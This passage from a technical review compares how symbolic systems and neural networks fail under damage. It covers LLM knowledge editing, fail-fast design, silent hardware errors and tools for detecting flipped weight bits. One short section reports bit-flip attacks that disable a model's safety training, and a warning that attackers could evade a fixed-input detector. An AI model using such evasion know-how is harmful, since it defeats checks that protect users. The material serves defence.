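The order of the edits mattered too. Applying the same 1,000 LoRA edits to the Mistral model in three different orders raised the average error by 4.7, 9.0 and 14.9 points. The order of entry makes no difference in a plain list of unrelated facts. Anand's work is a single preprint on two fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

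### Whether the consequences follow

A successful update should also change what follows from the fact. If a company moves its headquarters from Paris to Rome, a model updated with the new city should also give Italy as the country. Ren and colleagues call this portability and note that many editing studies have overlooked it.

A symbolic system that derives the country from the city makes this update automatically. A language model may have learned "Paris" and "France" from different sentences, so editing the first answer doesn't guarantee that the second will change. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that weight-editing methods average less than 50 percent on tests of such consequences, and that larger models do better.

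Newer evidence is limited. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. One model got the logical consequences of its edits right 33 percent of the time and another 50 percent, but these figures are based on only nine and eight edited facts, respectively.

Ren and colleagues stored new facts as text outside the model and retrieved the relevant ones for each question. This simple method beat every weight-editing method they tested. It never changes the weights, so it can't overwrite the facts they hold.

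But storing facts outside the model brings back the problem of contradictory facts. Anand gave the models a collection with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for every question. The Qwen model answered 59.2 percent of the questions correctly before editing and 45.4 percent after 1,000 edits with MEMIT. The test was unusually hard because the search returned all three documents every time.

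### Separate and shared storage

As a rough rule, the evidence suggests that storing facts together rather than separately makes accidental losses partial instead of complete, but also makes a deliberate change to one fact more likely to disturb others. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment and Anand's comparison of edits with random noise both fit this rule.

The rule fails for symbolic systems when they hold the same information in more than one form. If the zoo's knowledge base also contains the facts that Pip is a penguin and that penguins are birds, the system can still conclude that Pip is a bird after losing statement 1. But repetition can also leave outdated conclusions in place after a deliberate change. If someone had entered "Pip needs a roofed enclosure" as a separate fact, the system would have kept it after being updated to record that Pip cannot fly.

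Damage to the justifications can have the same result. Suppose a bit flips in the record for statement 5, so that it cites statement 6 (110 in binary) instead of statement 4 (100). The system still holds statement 6 after the keeper's report, so it goes on recommending a roof for a bird that cannot fly.

Networks have exceptions to the rule too. Accidental loss does serious harm when it removes a super weight, and deliberate change can leave other memories fairly intact when the network learns new facts as a batch or trains on old facts alongside new ones.

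In both kinds of system, the harm depends heavily on how many other answers use the changed part, whether that is a general fact in Cyc or the super weight in Llama-7B. But if a knowledge base records its justifications, someone changing a fact can first list the conclusions that depend on it. Someone who edits a language model has no such list and must test for side effects afterwards, and the tests may miss them.

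## Whether gradual failure is safer than outright failure

Connectionists present graceful degradation as a strength, but an engineer may prefer a system that stops as soon as something goes wrong. People notice when a machine stops and can repair it, but one that keeps running with a small fault may give bad answers for months. So people who agree on how damage affects each kind of system could still disagree about which way of failing is better.

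### Fail-fast modules

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, argued for dividing a system into modules and making each one fail-fast, meaning that it either works correctly or stops. He worked at Tandem Computers, which sold machines that kept running when parts of them failed. A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. If it finds an error, it reports the failure and stops, and a spare module takes over within seconds. Errors are much simpler to contain this way because a stopped module sends no wrong results to the others (LibreTexts, *Wrapping Up Reliability*).

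A system needs fewer copies of a module if broken modules stop. It takes at least two working copies to outvote a broken one that keeps producing output, but one is enough if the broken one stops. Gray noted that von Neumann's design needed about 20,000-fold redundancy to average 100 years between failures, while the computers of 1985 achieved very high availability with two copies. Von Neumann assumed less reliable components, but Gray thought the main difference was that a failure in any bundle of wires brought down von Neumann's whole machine.

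Two copies protect a system only if someone notices when one fails. Suppose two computers do the same job, each fails on average once every $T$ hours, and a failed one takes $W$ hours to return to service. Both will be out of service at once about every

$$\frac{T^2}{2W} \text{ hours}.$$

If $T$ is 10,000 hours and the owner replaces a failed computer within 24 hours, this happens about once in 240 years. If nobody notices the failure for 50 days, this happens about once in five years, although the computers are just as reliable.

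Restarting often works because many software faults are temporary. Gray examined the error logs of a program that ran on several dozen Tandem systems. Whenever the process performing an operation stopped, a second process repeated the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the second process.

Tandem's customers reported one failure per system every 7.8 years on average, or about every four years after allowing for unreported failures. Conventional systems failed every week or two. Gray estimated that the Tandem machines had about 50,000 hardware faults during the study, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

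### When stopping is dangerous

Gray defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing on time. A stopped module is therefore reliable but not available. In a large conventional system, a simple fault could cause a 90-minute outage while operators restarted the machine and reconnected its users. One such outage every two weeks still leaves the system available 99.6 percent of the time, but Gray wrote that hospital patients and steel mills would not find this acceptable.

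In a moving vehicle, there is even less time to recover from a failure. At 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, a car whose steering program takes five seconds to restart travels 150 metres with nothing steering it. If the program instead keeps running and sends 20 commands a second, one of them slightly wrong, the car follows the wrong command for 1.5 metres before the next one, based on a new measurement of the car's position, can correct the error. In this case, a slightly faulty program is much safer than one that stops.

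But this holds only if the errors are small and don't persist. A flipped bit in a stored weight can push the car in the same direction at every command until someone reloads the weights, and a flip in the top exponent bit could turn the wheel as far as it will go. A car therefore needs a controller that limits the size of each error as well as how many occur.

It also matters whether the system can quickly reach a safe state. A train can usually brake and wait, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A car can stop at the roadside, but it needs working steering to get there.

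### Damaged language models that still sound right

Gradual failure is also less useful if the users can't tell that it has begun. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of language models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They tested three models on competition mathematics and eight on programming, at error rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000, with ten trials at each setting. They sorted the corrupted answers into four classes:

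| Class | What the output looks like | Where it was common in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Logical corruption | Fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops | Low error rates |
| Language drift | Grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese | Intermediate rates |
| Premature termination | An answer that ends before the reasoning is complete | Intermediate rates |
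| Token corruption | Repeated or meaningless tokens | High rates |

The mildest damage therefore produced the errors that are hardest to notice. A string of meaningless tokens is obviously wrong, but a fluent derivation with one bad step can mislead a reader who cannot check it.

The change was more sudden in the programming task. Logical corruption was the most common class up to a rate of one flipped bit in a billion, but above that rate every corrupted answer was a string of meaningless tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict rules of program code. Strict rules explain why a slightly wrong program fails its tests, but not why the model stops writing recognizable code. The two tasks were also run on different models, which may explain some of the difference.

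A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits. At one flip in a billion, about 112 bits change, and about seven of those are top exponent bits, so a sudden collapse near this rate is not surprising. At one flip in a trillion, most copies of the model have no damage, so some of the logical errors at the lowest rates may be mistakes that these fairly small models would have made without any damage.

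According to Wen and colleagues, data-centre memory with error correction typically has between one error per trillion bits and one per 100 billion, while memory on the processor chip at normal voltage has between one per 10 billion and one per 100 million. The programming models collapsed at an error rate within the second range. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Chai and colleagues found that one fault in a processor's registers caused an abnormal outcome in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and that eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. If each fault independently had the same chance of doing harm, the figure for eight would be

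$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 = 0.859.$$

The close match suggests that the faults mostly acted separately. The share of bad runs grew gradually with the number of faults, but the user of any one run would get no warning from this.

A model's good score on ordinary tasks after random noise is added to its weights also does not show that its safety training is intact. Such noise can affect some abilities more than others, as Gan and Isola found with other tasks.

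### Silent errors in data centres and training runs

Fail-fast design has been the dominant approach to fault tolerance for over 40 years, but Helland argues in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* that cloud computing is making it harder to apply. The method depends on detecting when a component has gone wrong, which is not always possible. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that pass their manufacturing tests but sometimes miscalculate, with no symptom other than the wrong result. Such cores are extremely rare, but a company with a large fleet of servers will have some.

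Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bit flips of the kind radiation causes. It attributes the higher rate to the increased density of the circuits in AI chips.

During training, such an error may produce a "not a number" value, which marks a calculation with no valid numerical result. This value spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster halts. The error may instead produce a plausible but wrong gradient, one of the numbers that determine how training changes the weights. Every machine in the cluster then uses the wrong gradient, and training appears to continue normally. Meta calls this an "illusion of progress" and says it can take weeks or months to notice. In Meta's experience, silent errors waste more time than faults that visibly stop the cluster.

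A faulty chip running a trained model can give wrong results to thousands of users. Meta warns that these results can also bypass policies on privacy and integrity.

A network's tolerance of small errors makes them harder to find. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes injecting faults into the training of a model with 60 million weights. For most bit positions, the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to that of a fault-free run, but every faulty run ended with different weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found the same pattern on faulty machines from a real data centre. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, but someone who watched only the loss would have missed these faults.

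In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty graphics processors from ByteDance's training clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. In ByteDance's experience, the usual stress tests missed more than 60 percent of faulty chips.

In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved point. The loss rose sharply in at least six runs, but the later spikes came at different steps from the earlier ones, and some runs looked normal. A programming error would usually have recurred at the same point. In other cases, a silent error caused a crash, but only after the program had moved on to different code. That code was correct, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place.

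Zheng and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a faulty chip by repeatedly rerunning the software. The costs are percentages of the computing needed for a full training run:

| How often the fault visibly changes the loss | Cost of retraining | Cost of debugging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.51% | 290% |

A fault that is visible every time takes almost no computation to find, but one that is visible once in 10,000 times takes nearly as much as three complete training runs.

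Robustness can hide software bugs in the same way, as it did in 2025 when Anthropic's tests missed bugs in Claude. One of them affected a version of the model for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

### Symbolic programs that fail without stopping

Many symbolic systems keep running when damaged, so their brittleness doesn't have the advantage of making failures visible. In Danglot and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the quicksort runs that went wrong finished without crashing, as did about four in five of the bubble sorts that went wrong in Schulte and colleagues' study.

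Four of the five programs that Rinard and colleagues tested crashed when they accessed memory out of bounds. These few experiments suggest that conventional programs tend to crash when an address is wrong and to give wrong output when an ordinary value is wrong.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a defective processor that sometimes calculated the size of a compressed file as zero. The program that unpacked the files skipped any file with a size of zero, so it left out files that did have contents. Another program reported the missing data only later. The unpacking program had followed its instructions correctly, and skipping the files would have been right if they had been empty.

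Such a fault is hard to trace. According to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), engineers had to cut a program that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60, and neither the logs nor the health reports of the affected machines showed a problem.

Even software written to catch silent errors can have them. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports several bugs in its own error-checking code that gave plausible numbers instead of crashing. One bug made the error-correction routine fail and switch to a fallback without warning. The program that timed the routine didn't check whether the correction had worked, so it recorded how long the routine took to fail. It now stops with an error unless a trial correction succeeds first.

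The timing program was always conventional software, but it became fail-fast only after the repair. Programmers have to add this behaviour, which is often easier in a symbolic program because they can state exactly what a correct result looks like. To check a sorted deck of cards, a program only has to confirm that each card is higher than the one before it and that no card is missing. No similarly simple test can confirm that a language model's advice is sound.

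### When to stop and when to continue

Suppose stopping a damaged system costs $S$, while letting it run does harm at a rate of $h$ per hour for the $t$ hours until someone notices. Stopping at once is better if

$$S < h\,t.$$

Graceful degradation lowers the rate of harm, $h$, but it can raise the time to detection, $t$, by a larger factor. A website might identify 1,000 birds an hour. If damage makes every answer wrong and users complain within a minute, the site gives about 17 wrong answers. If damage makes one answer in 100 wrong and nobody notices for 30 days, it gives 7,200. Gradual failure is therefore safer only when something other than users' judgement reveals it, or when the individual errors do little harm.

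A system that stops whenever it suspects a fault will also stop for false alarms. While training its Gemini 2.5 models, Google repeated any step with suspicious measurements. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25 percent of steps were repeated and that 6 percent of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about 16 false alarms for every real error. Google could accept this ratio because each false alarm meant repeating only one step, but nobody would accept it if each alarm stopped a car on a motorway. Checking also takes time. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues protected the training of two small language models from silent errors. Doing so added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time.

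A backup makes stopping much less disruptive, provided the backup doesn't have the same fault. Gray warned that two processors running the same instructions in step will survive a hardware failure but not a programming bug, because both reach the bug together. Two copies of one neural network have the same weakness, since both will get the same pictures wrong.

Stopping after a fault is better for a bank transfer or a training run, where a delay does little harm compared with a wrong result and a spare machine can take over. Continuing to run is better for a patient monitor or a steering system with no backup that can take over in time, as long as its errors stay small and an alarm alerts someone that it needs repair.

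A large system can fail gradually even when one of its parts fails outright. When a group of chips failed during Gemini's training, Google's software dropped the group and continued with the others at about 97 percent of normal speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole run had to wait for replacement machines. Similarly, a car's main steering program could shut itself off after an error, and a simpler program on separate hardware could bring the car to the roadside.

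## Designs that combine symbolic structure with fault tolerance

Symbolic systems and neural networks have different weaknesses, so designers of AI systems have tried combining them. They want facts that people can inspect and change one at a time, as in a knowledge base, without losing a fact whenever a bit flips. Some store symbols as long patterns that survive damage, and others add exact checks to an ordinary neural network. A third approach uses a network to read the input and rules to reason about it.

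### Symbols as long random vectors

A vector symbolic architecture represents each symbol by a vector, here a list of thousands of randomly chosen entries that are each +1 or −1. Because the entries are random, the vector for "beak" is no closer to the vector for "feathers" than to the one for "Tuesday". *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) shows that a few operations on such vectors can build every data structure used in modern computing, and that the approach is Turing complete. This means that with enough memory it can carry out any computation a conventional computer can.

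Two operations are enough to build a record. Binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry, which ties a property to its value. Adding then combines several bound pairs into one vector. Here is a sparrow's record with only eight entries per vector:

| Property | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth: + − + + − − + − | Beak: + + − + − + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Covering: − + + − + − + − | Feathers: − + + − + − − + | + + + + + + − − |
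| Young: + + − − + − − + | Eggs: + − − + + + − − | + − + − + − + − |
| | **Record (sign of the sum)** | + − + + + − − − |

The program multiplies the record by the "mouth" vector to find out what kind of mouth the sparrow has. Multiplying by the same vector twice cancels out, so the first product turns back into "beak" while the other two stay scrambled. The result is + + + + − + − +, which matches "beak" in six of the eight entries and "feathers" and "eggs" in four each. A clean-up memory, which stores every known vector, then returns the closest match, an exact copy of "beak".

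If the seventh entry of the record flips, the result still agrees with "beak" in five entries and with each of the other two in only three. If the first entry flips instead, "beak" and "feathers" tie at five. Eight entries leave too little margin for error, so real systems use far more.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors of $N$ entries is

$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i b_i.$$

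The similarity between two vectors is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, which means they agree in exactly half their entries. For random vectors with $N$ entries, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 entries the standard deviation is 0.01, so two random vectors typically agree in 5,000 entries, give or take 50. Only about one pair in a billion would agree in 5,300 or more.

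In a sparrow record of this length, the answer to the mouth question agrees with "beak" in about 7,500 entries and with every other symbol in about 5,000. Flipping a random share $p$ of the record's entries multiplies the similarity by $1-2p$. After 30 percent of the entries flip, the answer still agrees with "beak" in about 6,000 entries, 20 standard deviations above chance. A single symbol tolerates even more flips because it starts with full agreement. Karunaratne, Schmuck and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust High-dimensional Memory-augmented Neural Networks* that the clean-up memory will almost certainly identify a 10,000-bit vector even after more than a third of its bits flip.

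*Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) explains that damage does not spread, because binding and adding work entry by entry. A failed entry affects only the same position in later results. By contrast, a damaged pointer can send a program to the wrong item.

As noise increases, a damaged pattern gradually becomes less similar to the stored original, but the clean-up memory still returns the correct symbol until the noise is too strong for it to find the match. It then returns an unrelated symbol. Chater and Oaksford's objection to arbitrary patterns applies here, since a badly damaged "sparrow" is as likely to become "teapot" as "finch".

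The protection also depends on the format of the entries. In *MIMHD* (2021), which tested classifiers with 4,000-entry vectors, flipping 10 percent of the bits caused a loss of 4.1 percent with 2-bit entries and 12.4 percent with 8-bit entries. *DistHD* (2023) found the same pattern and attributes it to flips in the more significant bits, which change an entry most. Vector length may matter less than expected. *A Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifier for Inference on Tiny Devices* (2022) found that vectors orders of magnitude shorter were about as robust, because their bits were all equally important. In standard floating-point weights, by contrast, one exponent bit can outweigh all the others.

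### An exact machine with unreliable weights

A finite state machine is a fully symbolic program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and chooses its next state based on the current state and the input. Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks*, built one inside a simulated Hopfield-type network of 10,000 units. Its eight states represented Greek gods, with 16 transitions between them. The input "overthrown by" moved it from Uranus to Kronos, but from Kronos to Zeus.

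Cotteret and colleagues represent each state as a random vector, which the network stores as an attractor. For each transition, they add terms to the weights that have almost no effect until the right input arrives. Each input silences its own set of about half the units. If the network is in the right state, the added terms then push it towards the next state. An input with no stored transition left the state unchanged, just as a rule does nothing when its conditions are not met.

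To test robustness, they reduced every weight to its sign, +1 or −1, and then either added random noise or set most weights to zero:

| Damage to the weights | Transitions | Match with the stored states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2 | Correct | Nearly perfect |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5 | Correct | Reduced |
| More noise | Wrong | None |
| 98% set to zero | Correct | Nearly perfect |
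| 99% set to zero | Correct | Reduced |
| More set to zero | Wrong | None |

With noise of 2, a weight that reads +1 has a 38 percent chance of having been −1. With noise of 5, the chance is 48 percent, so a single weight carries almost no information.

The network still works because each unit adds up 10,000 weights. Every weight combines contributions from all the states and transitions, so its sign is right for any one state only about 55 percent of the time. Over 10,000 weights, that small majority adds up to a net total of roughly 1,070 in the right direction. Noise of 5 in each weight adds up to about 500, which gives the wrong sign to only about one unit in 50. Halving every weight would do no harm, because a unit uses only the sign of its total, whereas scaling the weights made the naming and tea-making networks collapse.

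The deletion test was milder than it looks, because Cotteret and colleagues kept the largest weights and removed the rest. The network also had a great deal of spare capacity. They found that a network of $N$ units can hold a machine with $Z$ states and $E$ transitions if

$$Z + 2.2E < 0.10N.$$

For the Greek gods, the left side is about 43 and the right side is 1,000, so the machine used about 4 percent of its capacity. This further supports the spare-capacity critics.

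The network also uses a lot of memory to store very little. A list of the next state for each of the 16 transitions needs 48 bits, while the network has 100 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, the same memory could hold about two million copies of the list, and a vote among them would also survive heavy damage. The network's advantage is that, like von Neumann's bundles of wires, it needs no separate voter, because every unit does its own counting.

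The network is easy to edit because its original weights are a sum of terms from each transition. Adding a transition means adding its terms, and subtracting them would remove it without retraining. Each new transition interferes slightly with all the others, but the formula gives the limit on how many can be stored in advance. Nobody has a comparable formula for editing facts in a language model.

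Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware*, used the method for arithmetic. Their 23-state machine reads a binary number one digit at a time and ends in the state for the number's remainder after division by 23. At each step it doubles the current remainder, adds the new digit and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. For 68 (1000100 in binary), it passes through 1, 2, 4, 8, 17 and 11 and stops at the correct remainder, 22. The machine gave correct results in simulation with noisy 1-bit weights and on Intel's Loihi 2 research chip with 8-bit weights.

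A four-state counter also ran on an array of 4,096 real memory devices. It made the correct transitions even though one row of devices gave almost no current. The counter used exactly orthogonal vectors because, with only 64 units, random ones would have overlapped too much.

### A network that writes to a robust memory

Karunaratne and colleagues used long vectors as the memory of an image classifier. A five-layer network turns each picture of a handwritten character into a vector with 512 entries. To learn a new character, the system stores the vectors of a few examples in its memory without changing the network's weights. This avoids the overwriting that McCloskey and Cohen found. To classify a new picture, the system compares the new picture's vector with all the stored ones.

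The standard training formula tends to make the network produce opposite vectors for different characters, but a vector has only one exact opposite, and the system needs to separate many characters. Karunaratne and colleagues changed the formula so that the vectors become unrelated, like random ones. This raised accuracy by up to 19.6 percent in the hardest task, which had 100 characters and five examples of each.

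That task needs 500 vectors, with 256,000 entries in total. The team stored each entry in its own phase-change device, a tiny component that holds a value imprecisely as electrical resistance. According to IBM Research's *Mimicking the brain*, accuracy was 2.7 percent lower than with high-precision software.

The memory protects only the vectors the network writes into it. If the network turns a badly written A into the vector for H, the memory will match it to H.

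### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most language models store their knowledge in ordinary weights, so engineers have looked for ways to protect those models without redesigning them. One way is to use a checksum, an extra total that reveals a mistake in a calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies two rows of inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the weights 2 and 1. The outputs are 4 and 10, which add up to 14. To get the checksum, the system adds the two rows together to get (4, 6), then multiplies that row by the same weights, which also gives 14. If a fault changes the output 10 to 42, the outputs add up to 46 and no longer match the checksum.

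A checksum of this form doesn't detect a weight that was already wrong when the checksum was computed. If the second weight has changed from 1 to 5, the outputs are 12 and 26, and both totals are 38. Detecting this error would require a total recorded before the damage.

Checking every multiplication in a language model takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues checked only the layers that output no more numbers than they take in, because they had found that errors do more harm there. Checking these layers recovered between 80.04 and 90.31 percent of the accuracy lost to faults in their three models. The protected layers did about 31 percent of the multiplication work, but this figure counts arithmetic operations, so the extra running time could be different.

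They also tried producing the first token of an answer twice. The model reads the prompt, produces the token, and then repeats only the last step using its saved record of the prompt. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the answer and starts again. This caught 82.20 percent of the harmful faults and made the first token take 3.37 percent longer. The test included only errors in computation. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the saved record, so the model produced the same wrong token twice. The method also requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and it does not check later tokens.

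A safer number format was less of a bargain. Huang and colleagues switched Phi's most vulnerable layers to 8-bit integers. On one set of science questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.76 to 83.01 percent, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.20 to 84.39. The change raises average accuracy only if faults strike more than

$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 1.25} \approx 39\%$$

of answers. Real faults are far rarer than that. Giving the model more worked examples in the prompt also helped. With ten examples instead of none, accuracy under faults rose from 78.46 to 81.76 percent, while accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable.

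### Finding and repairing damaged weights

Even when a damaged language model chooses the right token, the numbers it computes to choose it will usually have changed. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect flipped bits. While the model is known to be intact, the program runs it on a fixed test input and records the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. The program later repeats the test, and any difference in the numbers means that something has changed.

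They flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. Longer test inputs caught more of the flips but took more time:

| Tokens in the test input | Llama-3.1-8B: flips detected | Extra running time | Phi-4-mini: flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
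| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

With 200 tokens, the method detected 91.1 to 99.8 percent of flips across the ten models and added 1.0 to 7.7 percent to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and did not noticeably worsen the models' predictions. Phi-4-mini probably did best because it stored its weights as 8-bit integers, where even the smallest flip moves a weight by a whole step.

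LM-Fix can also repair the damage. It first clears the computer's cache in case the error is there. If the test still fails, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to narrow the error down to particular weights, then recovers those weights by solving equations based on stored totals. For example, suppose two weights are 4 and 7, and the stored total is 2 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 29. If only the first weight is damaged, its original value must be (29 − 3 × 7) / 2 = 4. LM-Fix treats the bits of each weight as a whole number, so rounding doesn't affect the result. The stored totals take up between 1.9 and 5 percent as much memory as the model, and repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

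Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested attacks that disable a model's safety training by flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits. LM-Fix detected every attack and repaired the damage. However, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) warn in *BitFlipScope* that a fixed test input may not exercise every weight, which an attacker who knows the method could exploit.

BitFlipScope can find a damaged Transformer block without any record of the intact model. Each block only adds its output to a running total, so the program can slightly increase or decrease one block's contribution and measure how the model's error changes. The error changes little if the block is healthy, but if the block is damaged, the error rises sharply when its contribution increases and falls when the contribution decreases. The program then removes the damaged block's contribution entirely.

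Karamat and colleagues flipped a single bit chosen for its importance, at four places in each of two Llama models. BitFlipScope found the right block every time, and it raised no false alarms on an intact copy of the smaller model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | Intact | After one flip | Damaged block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

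A single damaged block therefore did far more harm than a missing one, so the other blocks could evidently do without much of its work. When a clean copy was available, the program used it to find and replace the damaged weights, which restored full accuracy. However, these faults were severe, and a fault that lowered accuracy by a point or two might not stand out from the normal differences between blocks.

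These tools catch different faults. Producing the first token twice can catch a momentary error, but a damaged weight will usually give the same wrong token both times. LM-Fix can catch a damaged weight, but its test runs after the model has written its answer, so it misses momentary errors that have already passed. None of the tools can detect a mistake that the intact model would also make.

### A network that reads and rules that check

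Neurosymbolic systems can catch some mistakes. In a common design, a neural network turns a picture or a sentence into symbols, and a rule engine draws conclusions from the symbols or checks them against known rules. The network handles messy input, and the rules stay exact and easy to edit.

The weak point is where the network passes its output to the rule engine. Suppose a network extracts the three facts for the bird rule from photographs. If each fact is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 94 percent of the time. When the network misses a sparrow's beak, the rule engine receives "no beak" as a fact and, correctly for that input, concludes that the rule does not apply. Any uncertainty in the network's output about the beak is lost when that output is converted to a symbol. Evans and Grefenstette's digit-comparing system had the same weakness.

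Rules can catch a misreading if the input contains more information than the task needs. If the input is "17 + 25" and the network reads the 7 as a 1, the symbolic part correctly computes 11 + 25 = 36, and the misreading goes undetected. But if the input is "17 + 25 = 42", the same misreading produces "11 + 25 = 42", which the checker can identify as false.

In this case the checker can also find the mistake, because changing 11 back to 17 is the only single-digit change that makes the equation true. The rule of addition acts like Hamming's check bits, because it makes most misreadings invalid and leaves only one valid reading nearby. If the network reads each digit correctly 98 percent of the time, it gets all six right in about 89 percent of such equations. Nearly all the remaining 11 percent would fail the check instead of going unnoticed. The exceptions are misreadings that form another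 true equation, such as 11 + 25 = 36.

The network can also pass probabilities to the rules instead of definite symbols, which makes the handover less abrupt. For example, it might report a 60 percent chance of a beak, and the rules could combine that with other evidence. Repeated faulty readings can still make such a system overconfident, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. That study and *ANDRE*, both from 2026, concern faulty data, so they do not show what happens when the memory that holds the rules is damaged.

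### Comparing the protection

| Design | Faults it covers | Cost | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols as random vectors | Scattered errors in stored symbols or weights | Hundreds or thousands of entries per symbol, and 100 million weights for eight states | Misread inputs, and the program that runs the system |
| Checksums and a repeated first token | Errors during computation | Extra work on about 31% of multiplications, or 3.37% more time to the first token | Weights that were already damaged, and most later tokens if only the first is repeated |
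| LM-Fix | Lasting damage to stored weights | 1.0–7.7% more running time with a 200-token test, and 1.9–5% more memory for repair | Momentary errors, and mistakes the intact model makes |
| Network with a rule checker | Misreadings that break a known rule | Writing the rules, and collecting redundant input | Misreadings that obey the rules, and damage to the rules |

The overheads are not directly comparable because the researchers tested different systems against different faults. But the methods can be combined, and one can often handle faults that another misses with little added overhead. A rule checker is usually small. Three copies of the bird rule and an 8,000-bit program to run it would take about 25,000 bits, while three copies of a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take 336 billion bits. An engineer could protect the rules with error-correcting memory and voting,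 and use something like LM-Fix for the network.

A misreading that breaks no rule would still go undetected. If an intact network mistakes a toy sparrow for a real one, its weights pass every test and the bird rule applies correctly to the facts it receives. Detecting that error requires evidence from another source, such as a second sensor that measures body heat.
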